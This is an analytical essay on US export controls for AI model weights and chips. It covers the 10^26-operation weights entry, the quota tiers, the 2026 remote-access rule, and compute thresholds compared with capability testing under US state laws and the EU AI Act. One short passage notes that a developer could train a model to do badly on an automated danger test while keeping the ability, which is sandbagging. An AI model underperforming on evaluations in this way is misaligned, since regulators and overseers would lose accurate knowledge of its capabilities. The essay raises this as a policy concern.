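|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

The line could rise but not fall, because Note 2 states that the figure "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Researchers regularly publish more efficient training methods, which reduce the compute needed to match a given model. Without Note 2, a method that halved the requirement would have lowered M in the example from 2 × 10^26 to 10^26, and the closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have needed a licence after its developer had already sent it abroad. The note gave exporters certainty but weakened the control. A developer using the new method could train a closed model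 with just under 2 × 10^26 operations, make it about as capable as one that would previously have taken almost 4 × 10^26, and export it without a licence.

The control was therefore only partly a capability line. Benchmark scores determined where the line stood, but the final comparison was between two amounts of compute. BIS described Note 2 in the preamble as releasing closed models "less powerful" than the best open model, which does not quite match the regulation. If M is again 2 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations needs no licence, even if its developer's private techniques have made it better than every open model. A closed model trained inefficiently with 2.5 × 10^26 operations still needs a licence, even if it scores worse than the open one. BIS had written that closed developers had such private techniques, so it could have expected the note to release some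 models that were better than any published model.

Finding M would also have been difficult. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* observed that the note let the scale "float upwards" with published models, and suggested that exporters might struggle to classify a closed model against an open one. An exporter could make the comparison itself by relying on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (a government body that tested advanced models) and the Department of Energy, if they published any. Otherwise it could ask BIS for a ruling. The regulation did not name the benchmarks, explain how to combine them or give a starting value for M. Two experts could easily produce estimates of M that differed by a factor of two, enough to decide whether a model needed a licence, whereas two laboratories that assay the same graphite will agree on its purity.

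The moving line fits BIS's stated aim of delaying the spread of each generation of models. In effect, a closed model would stay controlled until open developers caught up with it. By contrast, when a country outside the nuclear suppliers' group begins to sell a listed item, the item stays on the list until the members agree to remove it. Under Note 2, an open model from any company, whether Meta or a Chinese developer, would have raised the American line automatically.

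### Which models met the definition in January 2025

BIS named no model that fell under the entry when it published the rule. It described models trained with 10^26 operations as "the next generation", which suggests that it knew of few or none in use. The developers of the leading closed models did not disclose their training compute, so outsiders could not compile a reliable list. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold.

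The largest companies could get enough chips to cross the line. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, the rate assumed earlier for Meta's training run, 16,000 chips would take about six months to complete 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would take about 29 days. A developer could have finished such a run by January 2025 without announcing it.

The two notes would probably have made no difference at that point. Every known open model was below 10^26 operations, so M almost certainly was too, and the threshold stayed at the figure in the heading. The allowance for further training was not needed either. Someone who took Llama 3.1 405B and used the full 2.5 × 10^25 operations would have reached a total of 6.3 × 10^25, which the entry did not cover anyway. Both provisions would have begun to matter only as open models approached 10^26.

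## Controlling chips and access to them instead of models

The 2025 rule restricted both the weights of advanced models and the chips that developers use to train them. BIS had controlled chips since October 2022, more than two years before it wrote an entry for weights. In November 2026 it deleted that entry, kept its controls on chips and added a new one on renting them. For now, US policy follows the view that controls belong on hardware. Nvidia and other chipmakers also opposed the 2025 rule, but they objected to its limits on chips.

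### What makes hardware easier to control

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than model weights because they are physical objects that customs officers can count and buyers cannot copy. Their makers also publish their performance. A thief can carry a copy of Llama 3.1 405B on a portable drive, but the roughly 16,000 chips that Meta used to train it fill a large data centre. Few companies can design competitive AI chips and fewer still can manufacture them, so a government has few sellers to supervise, as the first nuclear suppliers did.

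A chip control also takes effect before a model exists, so nobody has to predict how dangerous the model will be or audit how many operations were used to train it. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. By 2030 they planned to build clusters of chips many times larger than any in existence. If capable models continue to need large clusters, a government that limits the clusters also limits the models, including those of developers who would never report a training run.

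BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which exporters and officials can each calculate from a chip's specification sheet and get the same figure. They multiply the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. A cluster's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs.

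### Three groups of countries and a quota for most of them

The 2025 rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, and how easily a buyer could get one depended on where the buyer was. Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules* describes three tiers, with few restrictions on the first, moderate ones on the second and severe ones on the third. The first tier was the same 18 allied places that qualified for the weights exception. The third included Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The second tier covered all other countries, more than 100 of them.

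BIS gave second-tier countries quotas. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country had used up its allocation, and presume denial after that. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year (about 1,700 H100s), needed no licence.

Companies that built data centres could apply for "validated end user" status, which spared them from seeking a licence for each shipment. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two versions of this status. Holders of the "universal" version could build in many countries, but BIS limited how they could distribute their computing power across those countries. The "national" version came with a cap on chips for each country.

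The tiers treated allies differently. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, so the operator of a data centre in Lyon could order chips freely, while one in Warsaw or Lisbon had to compete for a share of a national allocation.

### Why chipmakers opposed the quotas

Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices argued that the limits could push some countries to buy AI technology from China instead, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that "they couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. A European Commission spokesman said EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits because those countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

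The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the chip industry's trade body, objected in its public comment that the rule was too broad. BIS had written that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. The association called this "simply incorrect" because the licence requirement applied to mainstream data-centre and consumer products, regardless of how the buyer used them or how few it had. The requirement also applied to older chips and servers already in use around the world.

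The companies had a financial interest in the outcome, but their argument doesn't depend on it. A quota on Poland keeps chips from China only if Polish buyers would have passed them on or rented them out to Chinese companies. Blocking any other sale loses revenue without improving security, and gives a Chinese supplier a chance to win the customer. Once a country has built its data centres around Chinese hardware and software, the United States also loses the power to attach conditions to later sales. Nuclear suppliers face the same problem of foreign availability.

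How much this matters depends on whether Chinese companies can make enough good chips to supply foreign buyers. If they can't, a customer who reaches the quota has to wait, and the quota limits computing power as BIS intended. BIS took the competition seriously enough to warn companies, on the day it abandoned the quotas, that using Ascend chips from the Chinese firm Huawei "risks violating" US export law.

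The case for some control beyond China was also stronger than the chipmakers acknowledged. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the US tightened its controls on China, and that much of the computing power went to Chinese customers. A licence requirement for those four countries would have addressed that problem without affecting Poland, and BIS eventually adopted one.

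### Little said against the weights control

There was little published criticism of 4E091, the entry for model weights, and most of it was technical. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned that exporters might struggle to compare a closed model with the best open one. That is a reason to write a clearer entry, but it doesn't show that controlling weights is wrong in principle.

When officials announced the rescission, they gave no specific reason for dropping the control on model weights. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) does not mention weights. It says the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The first reason could apply to any part of the rule, and the second is about the country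 tiers. The summary of the regulation that finally deleted the weights control, 4E091, adds only that the government had never enforced the 2025 rule.

The weights control was therefore repealed along with an unpopular system of chip quotas. The repeal shows that the control had no supporter in the new administration with enough influence to save it, but is weak evidence that officials had examined the idea and found it unsound.

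### From announcement to repeal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, ordered enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS promised a regulation to repeal the rule formally and another to replace it, which took 18 months. Until then, 4E091 stayed in the published regulations, although the government had said it would not enforce it.

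The same day, BIS issued guidance that began to shift attention from the sale of chips to their use. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train AI models for a customer headquartered in China or another embargoed country, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that already had the chips, or an American who helped with the training, might also need a licence if they knew the same things. BIS added that it might put foreign companies that trained such models on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers, even if they had broken no rule.

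This was a catch-all like the one the nuclear suppliers adopted in 2004. It had no threshold, so a small training run could fall under it, but it depended on what a supplier knew about its customer's customer. If a Chinese company said it was training a shopping assistant, the supplier would have little reason to seek a licence.

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on direct sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, and for equivalent or weaker chips. According to the Federal Register notice, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.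 The rule also limits sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the United States raised tariffs on chips at the same time, using the same performance thresholds.

In March 2026 the Commerce Department denied that it would bring back the quotas. On 15 November BIS (2026) released the promised replacement, an interim final rule that it described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely credit others with their own regulations, and the law firm WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

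The regulation, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It removed 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule that had extended American law to models trained abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the other deletions, including the worldwide licence requirement for chips, the exception for small orders and the exception that let allied companies receive weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the 2025 rule's licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for chips.

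### A licence above 12 million TPP

Under the older controls, a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it could apparently rent time on the same chips in Malaysia. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations addresses this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

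*BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five of the 72-B200 racks that Nvidia sells as a unit. The amount of computing power that a Chinese company can rent without a licence stays the same as chips improve, so the number of chips it can rent falls.

That amount is small by the standards of the 2025 weights control. Dividing TPP by 16 gives the peak speed for 16-bit numbers:

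12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second.

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40 percent of peak speed, they complete 3 × 10^17 operations per second, and reaching 10^26 takes

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about ten and a half years. Training entirely in 8-bit numbers would halve the time. To finish in 90 days with 16-bit numbers, a developer would need about 43 times the threshold, or some 32,500 H100s. In a full year, a customer at the threshold could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

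BIS says the rule restricts computing power at a level sufficient for "training or running" advanced models. The figure of 12 million TPP is better suited to running them. At 2 operations per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs 8.1 × 10^11 operations to generate each token. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, chips totalling 12 million TPP could generate about 93,000 tokens a second with this model, enough for nearly 2,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second. An intelligence service could make considerable use of that capacity, but the chips would be useless for training a competitor to the largest models.

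Suppose a Japanese company rents 400 H100s to a Chinese developer at each of two sites. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the company has networked the sites to share work as a single system, BIS treats them as "linked data centres" and adds their TPP together. The total of 12.7 million exceeds the threshold, so a supplier who knows about the arrangement needs a licence to send more chips there.

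The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If the Japanese company bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to the Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within a foreign country, and the company itself needs a licence. Data centres that were already above the threshold on 19 November 2026 have 90 days to get one.

The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight point out that it extends to a customer from an unlisted country that uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one. The supplier must therefore learn about its customer's customers. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on who owns and controls the companies renting its chips. If the data centre refuses to share them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt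 before shipping.

Two other parts of the rule deal with ways around a control on renting chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. BIS also made it harder for foreign factories to treat chips designed by Chinese companies as uncontrolled, because a company that can neither buy nor rent chips might have its own made abroad.

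### What each line covers

A control on access covers training runs of any size because it restricts the chips rather than the model. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s abroad could finish a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in under ten months. The 2025 entry would not have applied to the resulting model, because the run is only half the entry's threshold, but the data centre now needs a licence to supply the chips. It also needs a licence if the company only uses the chips to run a published model or one it has stolen. BIS also does not have to define an operation, trace generated training data or estimate the efficiency of the best open model.

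Once a model exists, however, the access control does nothing to stop its weights from moving. An American developer can sell a copy of a closed model to a bank in Brazil without triggering the chip rule, whereas 4E091 would have restricted the sale. The security conditions for storing weights abroad are also gone. Apart from the orders that BIS sent to Anthropic in June 2026, this is rather like controlling centrifuges but not enriched uranium. Nuclear suppliers control both, because a buyer who obtains enriched uranium doesn't need the centrifuges. A company that obtains finished weights still needs chips to run them, but far fewer than it would need to train the model.

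*BIS Buys a New Toaster* observes that the new rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed in Virginia has not left the country. The 2025 rule had partly closed this gap with a red flag for American cloud providers, which was part of its control on weights.

The 2025 rule placed no new limits on API access. Under the new rule, a foreign data centre that a developer uses to serve Chinese companies may need a licence if the computing power exceeds the threshold, because providing models to those companies counts as indirect access.

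### Dual uses, repeated revisions and doubtful authority

Chips are at least as dual-use as model weights. The same chips can be used to train language models, forecast weather and simulate proteins, and no measurement of a chip can show which use its owner intends. BIS acknowledges this by exempting "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The exemption covers only systems designed and used exclusively for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement. Like the condition on reactor use in the nuclear entry for graphite, the exemption makes the control depend on the buyer's stated use.

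A quantity threshold helps somewhat here, as it does for the easily made parts of a centrifuge. A university that rents 50 chips is far below 12 million TPP, whatever it does with them. But a Chinese laboratory that rents 1,000 chips to design medicines needs a licence, and BIS will have to judge its intentions.

The rule also gives up some of the main advantage of controlling hardware, which is that customs officers can count chips as they cross a border. They cannot see who rents those chips a year later. Finding out means checking contracts, tracing chains of ownership and relying on the operator to tell the truth. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at every one. It would struggle to train a single large model that way, because training needs fast connections between chips, but it could run copies of a finished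 model at each site.

BIS has revised its chip controls often. The October 2022 rules restricted chips based on both their computing power and how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. A year later BIS changed the technical parameters to close such loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, and the press expected updates at least once a year. Updates came more often than that, and Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of new rules between December 2024 and the first months of 2025.

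| Date | Main change to the US chip controls |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them |
| October 2023 | New technical parameters; more destinations; worldwide licences for exports on behalf of companies headquartered in embargoed countries |
| 2024 | Clarifications of scope; validated end-user status for data centres; further refinements in December |
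| January 2025 | Worldwide licence requirement, three tiers and quotas |
| May 2025 | Order not to enforce the January rule; guidance on training models for embargoed countries |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips sold to China |
| April 2026 | Later deadline for part of the rules on chip factories |
| November 2026 | January 2025 rule repealed; 12 million TPP threshold; licences for five more countries |

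The nuclear lists have changed far more slowly. Only some of the American changes altered the technical definition of a controlled chip. Many changed who could buy one, and these are harder to defend as keeping up with technology. Between January 2025 and January 2026, BIS went from planning a quota for Portugal to considering sales of H200s to China, and no change in the chips explains the shift. Companies that plan data centres years ahead therefore have to predict political decisions as well as technical developments.

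Lawyers also doubt that BIS has the power to impose all of the new rule. The agency's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the 2018 law to cloud computing. Congress has not passed it, and critics can point out that BIS asked for a power it now claims it already had.

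BIS can answer that it regulates the chip and not the service. It has always been able to attach conditions to the use of exported goods, and its regulations already treat a change to a forbidden use as a transfer that needs a licence. This argument is strongest for unsold chips. It is weaker for an operator that bought its chips lawfully and must now seek permission to keep its customers. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

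BIS also maintains that the October 2023 rule, which covers exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, already required a licence when a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier data centres "contestable". The claims are also hard to reconcile with the policy statement of May 2025, in which BIS said that supplying chips to train models for Chinese customers might need a licence if the supplier knew of a military-intelligence or weapons use. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. If a court rejected BIS's reading of the law, the agency could probably still require licences for new shipments of chips to foreign data centres, but it might lose control over the use of chips already there.

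## Compute as a first filter, with capability tests to decide

Controls on chips do nothing about a model that already exists, so a government that wants to restrict models still has to decide which ones are dangerous. Under entry 4E091, that decision depended almost entirely on training compute. A more cautious approach uses compute only to choose which models to test, and bases any restriction on what the tests show those models can do. The European Union and three American states have written laws that partly follow this approach, though they regulate developers, not exports.

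### Why a crude measure can still be useful

Heim and Koessler defend the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by tracing how compute relates to risk. More training compute usually lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data. Lower loss usually brings more ability, and more ability usually brings more risk. Each link has exceptions. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones at some tasks, and an ability can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because the errors accumulate along the chain.

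Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's data or code. A developer who cuts compute to escape the rule will usually get a weaker model. In a rough ranking of possible measures, Heim and Koessler rate compute "medium" for correlation with risk and "high" for ease of measurement and resistance to evasion. They rate capability tests "medium to high" for correlation with risk, but only "medium" for ease of measurement and "low to medium" for resistance to evasion. These ratings are their own judgement, not experimental results.

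They conclude from this that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duty attached to it should be. A compute figure can justify making a company notify the government and test its model. It can also justify some precautions, such as better security for the weights, if the company may drop those precautions once tests show they are unnecessary. Burdensome and lasting restrictions should depend on a better measure. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins some assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in detail only if it does. EU law requires online platforms to assess their risks to society once they have 45 million monthly users there.

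By this standard, 4E091's licence requirement was too severe to rest on a measure as crude as training compute. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold could escape the requirement if the best open models were capable enough, but not by showing that its own model was harmless. BIS had a reason to be cautious before any test results were in, since nobody can recall weights once a buyer has copied them. Heim and Koessler's principle allows for this, but the entry would have needed a way to lift the restriction after testing. The nuclear trigger lists are closer to a filter than 4E091 was, because most sales of listed items still go ahead.

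The compute threshold also has to be set at the right level. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds above, level with, and below the most advanced models of the day. A high threshold catches only the few models with unprecedented abilities and may miss dangerous models below it. A low threshold leaves a margin of safety but burdens developers of harmless models and the officials who must read their reports. In 2024 they put the most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU had set its threshold at the bottom of that range and the United States at the top.

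### The case for testing alone

Some critics would drop the compute filter. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that regulated large models partly by their training compute. He asked whether lawmakers should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". It is hard to see why the developer of a small model that can help someone make a weapon should escape scrutiny, or why the developer of a large, harmless model should face any. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes Newsom's question and disputes the view behind it.

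The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to base laws on. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts compute thresholds only as a way to get a few large companies to talk to the government, which it calls a "contingent and transitory need", and rejects them for any rule that imposes real costs. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a 2024 paper from the language-model developer Cohere, grants that compute is easy to compare across systems and available early, but warns policymakers against relying on it.

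Transformer replies that tests for dangerous abilities take experts, time and money. Without a compute filter, every new model would need them, including thousands that almost certainly pose no such danger, and many start-ups could not afford that. The filter spares start-ups because only models from very large training runs need the tests, and a company that can pay for such a run can also pay for the tests. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release.

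This argument is strong against requiring full expert testing for every model, but weaker against a rule that starts with a cheap automated test and sends only the high scorers to experts. Such a rule would replace compute with a filter more closely tied to the danger. However, a developer could easily cheat on the automated test by training a model to do badly on it while keeping the ability it is supposed to detect, and compute can't be cheated on in quite the same way.

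Specialised biological models are the hardest case for the filter. According to Heim and Koessler, tools for predicting protein structures and similar tasks need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, and their abilities depend much more on data quality. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many university laboratories. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds made sense for these models at all.

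Under Transformer's proposed two-stage system, developers would test every model above a compute threshold set just beyond the current generation. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the government would raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. The proposal is less useful once a test finds a dangerous capability. Better training methods then tend to let smaller training runs produce the same capability, so the threshold may need to fall, and each reduction brings in more and smaller developers. Transformer acknowledged this problem but set it aside.

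In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models in use, Ansari (2026) concludes that compute thresholds remain a useful first screen but are not enough on their own. He notes that the main threshold rules ignore inference compute, the operations a finished model performs when it answers. Few defenders of compute thresholds disagree that further measures are needed. Heim and Koessler, for example, wrote that most rules for AI should not depend on training compute, since harms such as discrimination in hiring arise from how people use a model.

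### The American figure of 10^26

The United States first put the idea into practice in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful models. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how they protected them, and give the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. The order named biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication among the subjects of those tests, but it did not require companies to pass any of them.

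The order set the figure at more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences. Both figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions after consulting the defence, energy, foreign and intelligence departments. The Secretary was then to update those conditions regularly. The owner of a computing cluster also had to report it if the machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could perform 10^20 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, a cluster completes 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The government would therefore have learned of most sites that could cross the model threshold quickly, whether or not anyone there planned to.

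President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order had by then shown compute-based reporting to be workable. There is little evidence for this, because the order lasted less than fifteen months, and in July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported as exceeding 10^26 operations.

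The states kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which applies to models above that threshold. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states.

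The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial changes. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report with each model release, stating the model's purpose and any restrictions on its use, and must report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, provide summaries of risk assessments, and undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, escape from control, or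 certain acts, including cyberattacks, without meaningful human oversight.

A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A small laboratory with wealthy investors but little revenue could train a very capable model and owe only the lighter duties. The revenue threshold is a judgement about who can afford to comply, and compute already measures that to some extent.

| Law | Training compute above | What crossing the figure triggers | Who can change the figure | Status |
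|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Reports to the federal government on training, security of weights and red-team results | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports on models; incident reports within 15 days; risk framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
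| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours | State legislature | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly outside audit if revenue exceeds $500 million | State legislature | Takes effect January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

Illinois also requires a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini writes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens can't sue under it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a procedure that could let developers meet the state's requirements by complying with equivalent federal rules, if Washington adopts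 any.

The state figures are harder to change than the federal one was because they are set by statute. From 2029, an Illinois agency will publish an annual report that may recommend updates, and California has a similar arrangement, but the legislature must still pass a new law to make them. An executive order can be updated faster, but a president can also cancel it in a day, as the revocation showed.

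### A presumption that a provider can challenge

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that amount but fell well short of the American threshold. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

The Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates only a legal presumption that it has these capabilities. The provider of a model classed this way, usually its developer, must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines that hold it.

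Suppose a company in Milan plans to train a general-purpose model for minority European languages with 2 × 10^25 operations. Its attempt to rebut the presumption would go as follows:

1. The company notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the figure or learning that it will. It cannot wait until release.
2. With the notification, it may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. It might show that the model scores far below the leading models in tests of coding, biology and cyberattack.
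3. The Commission assesses the arguments. If it finds them insufficient, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.
4. If the Commission accepts them, the company escapes the additional duties. It still owes those that apply to all general-purpose models, such as documentation and a copyright policy.

The burden of proof is on the company, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters expected few to succeed. The route may become more important as models improve. High-impact capabilities are defined by reference to the most advanced models, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations will be further from that standard each year, while the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it.

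The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, such as one trained with 6 × 10^24 operations that turns out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software. It can open an assessment on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It then considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, the kinds of input and output, tested abilities, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union has a large effect on the market. If the Commission decides that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model, it designates the model and the provider must meet the full duties. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and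 new reasons.

This filter is more flexible than the American ones but less predictable. As Heim and Koessler point out, the Act does not define what counts as an "equivalent" impact. A provider whose model is just below 10^25 operations knows that the presumption does not apply, but cannot predict whether the Commission will designate it as posing systemic risk anyway. The state laws, by contrast, cannot cover a model below 10^26 operations, whatever its test results.

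The Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Under the AI Act, it must consider improvements in training methods and in hardware efficiency. Heim and Koessler think the reasoning behind including hardware efficiency may be confused. Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^25 operations, but they don't make a model trained with that many operations any more dangerous. Wider access could justify raising the threshold to spare small developers, but not to adjust for risk. In a study of hardware, Ansari mentions a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 with periodic reviews, and notes that the Act contains no formula for raising it.

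Every such law raises two practical problems: which operations to count, and how to treat a company that modifies someone else's model. The Act's preamble counts pre-training, the generation of synthetic training data and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training. They argued that research on how performance grows with compute concerned pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added about one percent to the total and at most about 14 percent, and that developers fine-tune too often to recount each time. Their second reason is weaker now because developers have greatly increased the compute they spend on reinforcement learning.

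The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address the second problem. They treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25. A bank that adapts such a model to its own documents will use far less. The guidelines also accept an estimate of total compute if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore be above the 10^25 threshold while acting in good faith.

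The Illinois text has no such share. It adds the compute used in the original run to that of any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but sets no minimum size for the changes that make a company responsible. On a literal reading, a start-up that lightly adapts an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations might become a frontier developer. With revenue below the law's threshold, it would not need the framework or the audit, but it would still have to publish a report on the model and give notice of serious incidents.

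### The thresholds developers set for themselves

The American state laws set no capability thresholds of their own. Illinois requires each large developer to explain how it defines and assesses "thresholds" for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards when a model reaches one. California's law is similar, and the EU's code of practice asks the companies that sign it to define tiers of risk. In each case the legislature set a numerical first filter but left the capability tests that follow largely to the companies.

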